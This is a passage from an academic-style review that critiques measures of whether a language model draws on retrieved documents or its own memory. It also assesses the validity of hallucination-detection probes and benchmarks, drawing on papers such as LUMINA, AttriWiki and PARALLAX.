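Yeh and colleagues call their knowledge-use score the information processing rate. It uses the logit lens to follow the model's top token through the layers. Let p be that token's final probability and p_l its probability according to the lens after layer l. Let H_l be the entropy, or uncertainty, of the lens's distribution at that layer. The rate is

R = [Σ l · (1 − min(p_l / p, 1))] / [Σ l / H_l]

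where both sums run from the first layer to the one before last. The term in round brackets is a shortfall. It is 1 if a layer gives the token no probability and 0 if the token has already reached its final probability. Multiplying by l makes a shortfall in a late layer count for more.

In an example model with four layers, three enter the formula, the entropy is 1 nat at each, and the final probability of "Paris" is 0.9. If the lens gives "Paris" probabilities of 0.45, 0.9 and 0.9 at the three layers, the shortfalls are 0.5, 0 and 0, and the rate is 0.5/6, or 0.08. If the probabilities are 0, 0.09 and 0.45, the shortfalls are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and the rate is 4.3/6, or 0.72.

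Models often sample their words, so the token in the answer is not always the most likely one. Yeh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the rate by the written token's probability divided by the top token's. If the model wrote "Lyon" with probability 0.1 when "Paris" had 0.9, the rate falls to a ninth of its value. This means an unlikely word gets a low knowledge score even if it came from the weights. The rate also still describes how "Paris" rose through the layers, although the model wrote "Lyon".

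The entropy term is harder to justify. It is a single number that divides the whole sum, so it can't give more weight to layers that process confidently, as Yeh and colleagues say it does. It makes the score rise with uncertainty. If every entropy in the second example were 2 nats instead of 1, the rate would double to 1.43, even though "Paris" would rise through the layers exactly as before. A knowledge-use score with discriminant validity would stay the same.

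This matters in practice because the entropy term seems to account for much of the score's ability to detect hallucinations. When Yeh and colleagues tested the two parts separately, entropy detected hallucinations better than the depth-weighted part in all four models (for Mistral-7B, an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61). The entropy term may also move in the wrong direction. *INTRYGUE* (2026) traces high entropy on well-supported answers to the mechanism that copies text from the documents. If the layers below the output show the same effect, using the document would raise the score for using memory.

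### The case for reading late settling as recall

If the lens already ranks the model's output token first at the middle layers, the later layers contributed little to that choice. If the token ranks first only near the last layer, the later layers contributed more, and Yeh and colleagues infer that the extra information came from the weights.

Two papers give some evidence for this. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tracked LLaMA-7B's predictions across its layers as it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. The predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while those for function words and words repeated from the question, such as "Nobel Prize", had barely changed since the middle of the network. The score depends on this pattern, in which recalled words settle late and copied words settle early. But the copied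 words were also easy to guess, and Chuang and colleagues wrote only that the model was "potentially" adding factual knowledge in the last few layers. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that removing feed-forward networks hurts performance on tasks where the model has to retrieve the answer from memory, and they expect little effect when the answer is in the prompt.

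*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) comes closest to LUMINA's own setting. It covers 500 questions on which the document and the model's memory conflicted. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final answer, and in 128 of those it stayed first until the last layer. Ma, Zhang and Nie attribute this to late feed-forward layers overwriting what the model had read, though they accept that some of the changes may be legitimate reasoning. Where their explanation is right, a high information processing rate does accompany reliance on memory.

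### Other reasons for a prediction to settle late

Late changes can also come from the prompt. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, showed models a series of examples with wrong labels and then asked them to classify a new one. Midway through the network, the models did better than at the end, because the later layers moved towards the wrong labels. In GPT-J, switching off the late attention heads raised accuracy from 37% to 48%, as much as switching off the late layers entirely. Switching off only the late feed-forward networks left it at 38%. So in that model, the late change came mostly from heads that copied from the context. (The benefit of switching off the heads was smaller in GPT2-XL and absent in GPT-NeoX.)

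In GPT-J, the prompt overrode a better answer late, whereas Ma and colleagues describe cases where memory overrides the document late. The information processing rate can be high in both, because its numerator depends only on when the winning token took over, not on whether that token came from the prompt or from memory.

The layer at which a token settles also depends on the kind of word. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, words like "the" first ranked top at around layer 5 of 32, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at around layer 20. They then asked for facts without supplying any document. For three-token answers such as "New York City", Pythia's first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. All three came from the weights,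 yet a score based on late settling would treat them very differently. One could reply that most of the recall happens in choosing the first token, but then the average over an answer would depend on how many tokens the name has. One-token facts emerged at around layer 15 in Pythia, earlier than ordinary nouns and verbs, which fits poorly with the idea that late settling indicates recall.

Gupta and colleagues also confirm that the plain logit lens, which LUMINA uses, is inaccurate in the early layers, where it gives common words far too little probability. The depth weighting limits the effect of this error, because the first ten layers of a 32-layer model carry only 11% of the weight in the numerator.

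Research on reasoning uses a nearly identical measure under a different name. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) count the share of tokens whose lens distribution comes close to the final one only in the last 15% of layers, and they interpret this share as thinking effort. On mathematics and science benchmarks, answers with more of these tokens were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.69. Each correlation was computed over only five groups of answers, which tends to inflate it, and the values ranged from −0.66 to 0.98. Still, late settling generally went with better answers, while LUMINA treats it as a warning sign. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the tokens after an equals sign settled late. A model usually has to compute such a number because it is neither in the prompt nor stored as a fact. This fits Yeh and colleagues' error analysis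 of LUMINA, where many of the unexplained errors came on tasks that need more reasoning.

The "effort" interpretation isn't established either. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites work concluding that deeper models don't use their extra layers for more complex computation. One detail in Chen and colleagues' example also favours Yeh and colleagues. Once the answer "13" had appeared in the text, it appeared in earlier layers when the model repeated it, as one would expect of a copied word.

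Yeh and colleagues also cite research on "saturation", the point after which the top token no longer changes, but that research gives little reason to connect saturation with stored facts. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) found that a model tends to settle on its first choice, then its second, and so on. They found the same pattern in a GPT2-XL with random weights, which has no knowledge to recall. In the trained version, the predicted word "artist" settled at layer 25 at one position in a text and at layer 40 at another. Settling therefore does not require knowledge, though knowledge could still affect how late a trained model settles.

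### Robustness of the scores

Yeh and colleagues varied several design choices in LUMINA and checked whether it still detected hallucinations. Replacing the cosine kernel with a Gaussian one made little difference at the best setting, as did using 50 or 500 tokens instead of 100. They also removed up to 30% of the sentences from the retrieved documents and added up to 30% of the retrieved sentences to the random documents. With these changes, the area under the precision-recall curve was stable for three models but fell by more than 0.1 for Llama-2-13B.

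This stability is desirable in a detector but harder to interpret in a measure of context use. Moving sentences from the retrieved document into the random one makes the two prompts more alike, so a score that measures context use should often fall. Yeh and colleagues report how well the scores detected hallucinations with this noise added, but not how much the scores themselves changed.

They also used one model to score another model's answers. Llama-2-7B detected hallucinations in Llama-3-8B's answers at least as well as Llama-3-8B did, yet the layers of Llama-2-7B can't show how much Llama-3-8B drew on its own weights. So LUMINA must be detecting, at least in part, something that a different model can pick up from the text, such as how predictable the answer's wording is given the document.

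## The view that the source can be learned from answers whose source is known

Sun et al. and Yeh et al. based their formulas on a theory of how reliance on a document should look inside a model. Other researchers start with examples. They collect answers already known to come from either the document or the model's memory, record the model's hidden states, and train a probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

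RAGTruth and HalluRAG label only errors, so this approach needs new data. Source labels give a probe the right target, but the probe's value still depends on how researchers establish the source and on what else differs between answers from context and answers from memory.

### Setting the document against memory

The usual method is to give the model a prompt that contradicts something it remembers, as in the entry that names Lyon as the capital of France, and see which answer it gives. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used contradictions about capital cities to identify "memory heads", which promote the remembered answer, and "in-context heads", which promote the one in the prompt. Scaling the output of a single head switched some answers.

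Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, covered a wider range of facts. They first had a model complete statements such as "OneDrive is owned by" and treated its answer, "Microsoft", as its parametric knowledge. They then put a contradictory statement before the same prompt, as in "OneDrive is owned by Toyota. OneDrive is owned by". They chose planted answers that the model considered very unlikely, so that "Toyota" could hardly have come from the weights. They classed the answer "Toyota" as contextual and "Microsoft" as parametric, and discarded any other answer.

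Linear probes then predicted the label from the model's activations before it answered. Tighidet and colleagues trained the probes on some kinds of relation and tested them on others, with equal numbers of each label. The highest accuracy was 87%, in Pythia-1.4B, at the end of the repeated phrase "is owned by". Accuracy varied with the random choice of training examples, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points. Probes on the first token of the prompt did no better than chance, as expected, since the contradiction comes later.

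In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect whether a passage contradicted or supported a model's remembered answer, and separate probes to predict which answer the model would give. In Llama-3-8B, the conflict probes reached about 90% accuracy and did best at around layer 14, while the answer probes did best at around layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects a source after it registers the conflict. They also found that when the model gave the passage's answer, the hidden states in layers 20 to 30 had more of their magnitude concentrated in a few numbers.

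### In-context and parametric heads

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used both conflicts, in which a document gives a false answer, and questions without a document. They traced each answer backwards through the network using layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that assigns each attention head a share of the credit for the output. They then compared each head's average credit when the model repeated a false answer from a document with its average when the model recalled a true answer unaided. They labelled the 100 heads with the largest difference in favour of the document as in-context heads, and the 100 with the largest difference in favour of recall as parametric heads.

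Switching off 20 heads of the relevant kind in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its success at answering by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting, while switching off random heads had little effect. The heads were identified on one set of questions but also mattered on another. Kahardipraja and colleagues also recorded the output of parametric heads while the model read "John Backus was born in" and inserted it while the model answered a question about Helena Bonham Carter's occupation. The model answered "computer scientist". In Llama, this method carried over the first person's details in 39% of cases, against 7% for random heads. This is better evidence than the damage from switching heads off, because it shows that the heads carry particular facts.

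The parametric heads are attention heads, which complicates Sun and colleagues' division between attention for context and feed-forward networks for memory. The roles of the two groups of heads also overlap, since removing the in-context heads made the model worse at answering without a document, probably because some of them process the question. A score based on the activity of the in-context heads would therefore partly measure how the model processes its instructions.

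Kahardipraja and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the heads most involved in copying. The probe measures how strongly these heads promote a given word, and it separated contextual from parametric answers with an AUROC of 94% to 98% across three models. They used prompts for which both answers were among the model's ten most likely words, so they could compare the two on the same input. But the false answer had replaced the true one in these passages, so the probe may detect only which answer appears in the passage. If the passage contained "Paris" and the model had also learned that answer in training, those heads might promote the word whether or not the model would have given it without them.

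### The objection to conflicts

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) argues that conflict designs confuse an answer's source with how the model resolves the conflict. The labels record which of the competing answers the model gave, so a probe can succeed by reading anything that helps predict that choice. The subject's fame may be one such cue, since Tighidet and colleagues found that when models kept to their remembered answer, the subject tended to be more common in a large collection of training text. Their first-token test doesn't rule this out, because the first token of "The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention" is "The", which doesn't indicate how famous the organisation is.

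Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, also reports that conflicts are rare in documents that a system has actually retrieved, and that synthetic datasets exaggerate their influence. A probe that works only when the document contradicts the model would be of little use to most RAG users. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test cases where the two sources agree.

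Still, with conflicts the model has both a document's answer and a remembered one for every prompt, so a probe can't tell the groups apart by detecting which source was available. Brink and colleagues lose this protection by avoiding conflicts.

### AttriWiki

Their dataset, AttriWiki, gives the model only one usable source at a time. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o mini choose up to three names from each. Three tests then checked whether the model under study could recall each name without seeing it. For King Henry III, in a passage about the Battle of Evesham, the tests work like this:

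- In a dialogue, Alice can't remember who was king of England during the battle, and Bob is about to tell her.
- A direct question asks who was king at the time.
- The original passage stops just before it first mentions him.

A name counted as known if the model produced it in any test. Models recalled roughly half of the names. For a known name, GPT-4o mini rewrote the passage to remove every mention of it, so the tested model had to rely on its weights. For an unknown name, GPT-4o mini left the name in and removed a different one, so that both groups contained edited text. It then added a sentence for the tested model to finish, such as "The author of the novel *Frankenstein* is named". This produced 24,336 to 27,244 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

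Brink and colleagues trained three probes on the hidden states, splitting the data so that no article appeared in both the training and test sets. They report macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the two labels. At the first word the model generated, a linear probe on the last layer scored about 0.84. A linear probe that learned how much weight to give each layer reached 0.91 to 0.92, and a small neural network scored about 0.01 higher. At the last token of the name, the best probes reached 0.95 to 0.96.

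The layer-weighted probe also transferred to other questions without retraining. On SQuAD, where each passage contains the answer, Brink and colleagues removed the questions that the model could answer without the passage, and the probe classified 92% to 99.6% of the answers to the rest as contextual. On WebQuestions, which has no passages, it classified 96% to 99.6% of answers as parametric. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would get every case right.

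### What the wording explains

Known and unknown names appear in different kinds of articles, so a classifier might be able to predict the label from the text alone. To measure this, Brink and colleagues trained classifiers on the passages without the model's hidden states. One used counts of words and word pairs, and another used a numerical summary of the passage from DeBERTa, a separate language model. They scored 0.65 to 0.67, where guessing gives about 0.5. Phrases such as "born in" were more common in contextual examples, and broad terms such as "countries" were more common in parametric ones.

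The control shows that vocabulary alone, as measured by simple classifiers, can't explain scores above 0.9, but it doesn't rule out other features of the text. Word counts can't capture whether a passage contains the name needed to complete its final sentence, because that depends on how two parts of the text relate. DeBERTa might capture it, but it was given only the first 128 tokens, and the unfinished sentence comes at the end. The language model has to search for the name in order to answer, so its hidden states could easily record whether it found one.

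### Earlier lessons from probing grammar

Researchers who used probes to study grammar had already found that high accuracy can mislead. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that predict parts of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might always have tag 3, and trained the same probes to predict it. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have learned far more of it by memorising words.

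AttriWiki would benefit from the same control. Whether a model knows a name depends mostly on the name, and a name like "France" can occur in many articles. Even when the training and test articles are separate, a probe can learn in training that "France" goes with parametric answers and recognise the word in the test. If Brink and colleagues gave each name a random source label and retrained their probes, they would see how much of the 0.96 could come from memorised names. The risk affects both positions they read, because the first word the model generates is nearly always the start of the name.

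A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested for this by removing a property from the hidden states of the language model BERT and checking whether BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to detect the property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no such classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing as many random directions lowered it only to 90%. But removing information about where phrases begin had almost no effect, although a probe could read it with 85% accuracy (against 59% for guessing). Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how important the property was to BERT's predictions.

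A source probe doesn't strictly need to pass this test. On Borsboom and colleagues' account, the model's dependence on a source must cause the signal, but the signal doesn't have to cause the answer, just as the mercury in a thermometer doesn't have to warm the room. Elazar and colleagues' result still matters because a model's states contain a good deal of incidental information, and a probe will learn any of it that matches the labels.

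### Familiarity, availability and use

In AttriWiki, two such properties match the labels almost perfectly. The model could recall all of the parametric names and none of the contextual ones. Every contextual name appeared in the passage, and no parametric name did. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), which compares a model's internal states on documents from its training data with its states on unseen ones, warns that such differences can't show whether any single answer came from context or memory. The same caution applies to differences between familiar and unfamiliar names.

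Brink and colleagues ran further tests on SQuAD that help separate the two properties. They paired questions the model could answer from memory with either the original passage or a random one. The table shows how the probe classified the answers.

| | Passage contains the answer | Passage is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Model can recall the answer | 87% contextual | 92% parametric |
| Model can't recall the answer | 92% to 99.6% contextual | Not tested |

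In the top row, the model can recall the answer in both cases, yet the probe's classification changes with the passage. Brink and colleagues rightly conclude that the probe does more than detect facts stored in the weights. They also conclude that models mostly use the context when either source could supply the answer. But a probe that detected only whether the passage contained the answer would give the same results, and nothing else establishes where those answers came from. Models' own reports of their sources raise a similar problem. In an example from *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model answers "Paris" with either a supporting or an irrelevant document, but reports using the context in the first case and its knowledge in the second. These reports might reflect what was available rather than what the model used.

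Better evidence comes from Brink and colleagues' test of their probe on contradictions like the OneDrive example, where both sources always offer an answer. Their probe had never been trained on conflicts, yet it scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for Tighidet and colleagues' probe. If Brink and colleagues' probe had detected only that the prompt contained an answer, it would have labelled every case contextual and scored 0.33. So it must respond to something about the answer the model gives. That could be the answer's source, or whether the word the model writes also appears in the prompt, as "Toyota" does and "Microsoft" does not. Sun and colleagues' context score doesn't distinguish these possibilities either.

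The probe's scores also varied by topic. For Mistral, it scored 0.84 on geographical facts but 0.37 on facts about companies and products. Brink and colleagues attribute the low score to AttriWiki, which contains almost no facts about who owns which product. This weakness is understandable in a detector, but it counts against the idea that the probe has found a general sign of where an answer came from.

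Brink and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B passages that contained the right answer in an unrelated context, to check whether the probes simply match words. Accuracy fell to 72% for the layer-weighted linear probe and to 54% for the neural network, which fits Hewitt and Liang's finding that more flexible probes can learn shortcuts. The linear probe seems to rely on more than matching words, though those words still influence it. Some of its apparent mistakes might be correct, because Brink and colleagues didn't verify that the passages were irrelevant, and seeing a name in a passage could help a model produce it.

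None of these tests covers cases where the passage supports the answer but the model is known to have recalled the answer from memory. To create such cases, researchers would need more control over what the weights contain, perhaps by fine-tuning a model on facts they choose. They would also need a way to establish that the model didn't read the answer in the passage.

### Wrong sources and wrong answers

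Brink and colleagues also compared the probe's classifications with the model's errors. The model could answer some questions only from memory, because the passage was random, and others only from the passage. When the probe indicated the wrong source, the error rate was up to about 70% higher for the memory questions and about 30% higher for the passage questions. These are relative increases, so a 70% increase would raise an error rate from 20% to 34%.

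This is some evidence that the probe detects more than whether the passage contains the answer, since that was the same for all the questions in each group. The model may sometimes have taken a wrong answer from a random passage, and the probe may have detected this. But the probe's classification might also change when the model is unsure. Comparing the wrong answers with the passages could help distinguish these explanations. If a model with a passage about Norwegian fisheries names a Norwegian minister as the author of *Frankenstein*, it probably took the name from the passage. If the probe classifies an answer as contextual but the passage contains nothing like it, the probe is probably wrong.

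Many answers were wrong even when the probe indicated the right source, as one should expect from a valid measure. A perfect source probe would classify the garbled ultrasound answer from RAGTruth as contextual, but someone grading the probe as a hallucination detector would count this as a mistake.

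## The sceptical view that hallucination signals track recall, confidence or the dataset

Older probes are designed to detect false answers, whatever their source. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, a classifier trained to judge from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. INSIDE, a detector from 2024, samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their hidden states vary, according to *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026). Most of this research uses questions without documents, so "hallucination" in this section means a false answer unless stated otherwise.

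Doubts arose when researchers tested the probes on new data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) cites a finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of their own training sentences. A probe that detects truth in general should classify "Lyon is not the capital of France" as true. Orgad and colleagues found that truthfulness probes could transfer between tasks needing similar skills, but often failed on other datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and that combining several probes didn't make them generalise reliably.

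Probes detect hallucinations very well within a single dataset. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on three datasets of paired examples. The signal lay mostly along one direction in the hidden states, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. Logistic regression, which is linear, reached an AUROC of 0.952, which casts doubt on the claim in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) that detectors need non-linear probes. But the direction could represent any property that consistently differs between the members of a pair, and Lee and colleagues limit their claims to paired data.

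### Errors built on real associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject of a question. A model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two often appear together in its training data. They call this an associated hallucination. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland, despite having learned no particular association between her and the city. They call this an unassociated hallucination.

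They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 facts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To classify the hallucinations, they blocked attention from the person's name, which largely prevented the model from using it, and measured the change in next-token probabilities by Jensen-Shannon divergence. They classed a hallucination as associated if this divergence exceeded the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

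Inside the model, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. Their hidden states at the name were about as large as those for correct answers, while those for unassociated errors were up to 5% smaller. Attention also carried about as much information from the name to the end of the prompt for associated errors as for correct answers. By layer 25, the final-token states of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, compared with about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute the higher similarity to the name having less effect, so that the states mostly reflected the wording the prompts shared.

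They then trained detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
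| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, which come from outside the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states did. Among the least-viewed people, 94% of answers were unassociated errors, compared with 34% among the most-viewed. A probe could therefore do well on these errors by detecting how famous someone is.

The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors partly explains the low scores for associated ones. Blocking the name is likely to change the probabilities most when the model had a confident prediction, so the associated class will contain many confident errors. That would help explain why answer probability can't distinguish associated errors from correct answers. They acknowledge a related circularity in using attention both to define the classes and to compare them. They point out that corrupting the hidden states at the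 name or the last token also had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors. This check is only partly independent, because they had selected the associated errors for depending on the name.

The failure of the hidden-state probes is harder to explain this way. A general sign of truth should still distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers, and these probes did so only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). That is still better than chance, so the states may contain some information about truth. Or the probe may have detected the type of question, if the model was more often right about spouses than about birth dates.

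Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to refuse questions they would get wrong. When they trained Llama on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly, so it did no better than chance at separating associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those questions to only 33%.

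### Planting a false clue

Cheang and colleagues studied associations that the models had already learned. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created their own associations, so they could vary an association's strength while holding the rest of the training data fixed.

They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise the attribute was random. They then trained small models similar to GPT-2 on biographies of 10,000 of these people.

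To test hallucination detectors, Wang and colleagues asked the model for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from its training data and of invented people whose names differed only in the middle name. Any birthplace the model gave for an invented person counted as a hallucination. The detectors included perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own words, two entropy scores, an attention score and a linear probe. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most did poorly at 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues further trained an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the synthetic biographies.

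As ρ rose, the models' answers about invented people increasingly followed the surname rule. The rule also gives the right birthplace for most of the real entries, so a model can answer both kinds of question in the same way. A detector then has little basis for telling the two kinds of answer apart.

This is strong evidence that a learned association can cause detectors to fail, because the experimenters controlled its strength. However, the test measures familiarity more than truth. The people with altered middle names have no birthplace, so the detector has to detect whether the model has read about a person.

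Wang and colleagues' mathematical argument has the same limitation. They consider a simplified learning problem in which some inputs follow a pattern that predicts their label 99% of the time, while other labels are random. The model predicts a number between roughly −1 and 1, and the detector flags any prediction close to 0 as a hallucination. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that fits its training data and still generalises will make confident predictions for new inputs that follow the pattern. The detector won't flag these predictions, but they are right 99% of the time, so the confidence is justified. The theorem shows that confidence can't distinguish a memory from a good guess, but it doesn't show that confidence can't distinguish true answers from false ones.

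Refusal training also worked less well when the correlations were stronger. Wang and colleagues added training examples that answered questions about unknown people with "I don't know". As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Models with 1 billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million. The detailed results show that most of the lost accuracy came from refusing questions about known people, so the models had trouble distinguishing known people from unknown ones. Wang and colleagues say instead that the training suppressed the models' knowledge.

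Wang and colleagues tested larger models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. They measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was higher, GPT-5 and three other models were more confident and gave more consistent answers. On two open models, the detectors got worse as overlap rose and were barely above chance in the group with the most overlap. In one example, a model said that the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to the Association for Computing Machinery in 2020. The right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the phrase "computer scientist" appears much more often with the Association for Computing Machinery. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, since questions with high overlap may differ from the others in many ways.

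### Clues in the question

A detector may also learn which questions are hard. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) studied probes that predict, before a model has written anything, whether it will answer correctly. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can do well by recognising the subject. It can also learn that yes-or-no questions are easier, because a guess is right half the time.

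To estimate the size of this effect, Seo and colleagues gave the questions to sBERT, a small text model with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict the errors of Llama-3-8B. The classifier had no access to Llama's internal states. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.83, while a probe on Llama's hidden states reached 0.89. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the classifier's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. Llama's confidence when told to answer in one word, which is a single number, scored 0.73 here, slightly higher than the probe.

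Seo and colleagues subtract the text classifier's score from the probe's to estimate how much the model's own state contributes. This estimate is rough because two detectors can reach the same prediction from different information. The gap is larger on new subjects (0.13 against 0.06), which suggests that the probe learned something beyond the subject area. But sBERT may be too small to encode which people are obscure, so the remaining gap could include the effect of fame that Cheang and colleagues found.

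### Answers already in the prompt

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that the design of several popular benchmarks also inflates detection scores. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B as the main model. They say that in four of these datasets the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. The model reads answers that someone else prepared, and the two may differ in wording.

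One control measured how similar the hallucinated answers were in wording to the reference answers, without using a language model's internal states. This text score had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The score needs the reference answer, so it is a fair comparison only when the prompt also contains that answer. Even then, it shows that the wording could reveal the label, not that a particular detector relied on it.

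A direct test on HaluEval is more persuasive. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, measures how hidden states change between upper layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on the prepared answers but 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself.

Other results on HaluEval therefore need caution. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval's question-answering part. Attention entropy in the first layer, which measures how evenly attention is spread, reached 0.87 to 0.94. The model has done very little processing by that layer, so the prepared answers probably differ in something simple such as length. INSIDE scored at chance, as one might expect, because it measures variation among answers the model samples itself, while the labels describe prepared answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu obtained only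 0.54 from SAPLMA on HaluEval, although the probes that reached 0.997 were of the same type. Results on this benchmark seem to depend heavily on how researchers build the prompt and which tokens they read.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the other two datasets in *PARALLAX* contain freely written answers. On one of them, HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both reached an AUROC of about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across twelve models. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens reached only 0.56, so the probes detected more than that simple measure of confidence. But the text score's AUROC on HaluBench is 0.77 in the main results and about 0.50 in a diagram in the same paper. If the higher figure is right, this dataset has artefacts too.

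On RAGTruth, where hallucination means a lack of support from the context, DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their own results include 0.78 for a method that compares hidden states across ten sampled answers. Most detectors did fail, but RAGTruth's labelled answers came from older models, so the hidden states reflect how Llama-3.3-70B processes those answers, not how it would produce its own.

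DRIFT also transferred poorly. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.60 in every case except training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench, which gave 0.73. The 0.73 could reflect a sign of hallucination that the two datasets share, or a shared artefact.

### Errors in the labels

Even a benchmark with natural answers needs a way to decide which ones are false, and researchers often automate this by comparing each answer with a short reference. INSIDE, for example, counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap, was above 0.5, and reported results for a similarity measure separately. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", one of the answer's six words matches. Precision is then 1/6 and recall is 1, which gives a usual F-score of 0.29, so the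 rule would label a correct answer as a hallucination. A detector that responded to the length of the answer could score higher because of this mistake.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with human labels for 900 answers, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people who labelled a shared subset had a kappa of 0.81. ROUGE-L, with its cut-off tuned on other answers, had a kappa of between 0.35 and 0.47 with the human labels. The best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below 0.5, and ROUGE-L still missed many hallucinations at those cut-offs. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that ROUGE missed many of the errors people identified.

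Language models can do better as judges, but their agreement with human labels depends on the instructions. When Valjakka and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to judge answers by whether the reference supported them, its kappa with the human labels was between 0.02 and 0.31. When they told it to mark only contradictions and false claims, kappa was between 0.62 and 0.78. Under the stricter, support-based standard, the judges often marked true details as hallucinations because the short reference didn't mention them. A detector trained on such labels may learn to recognise extra detail.

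### Probes that work on new data

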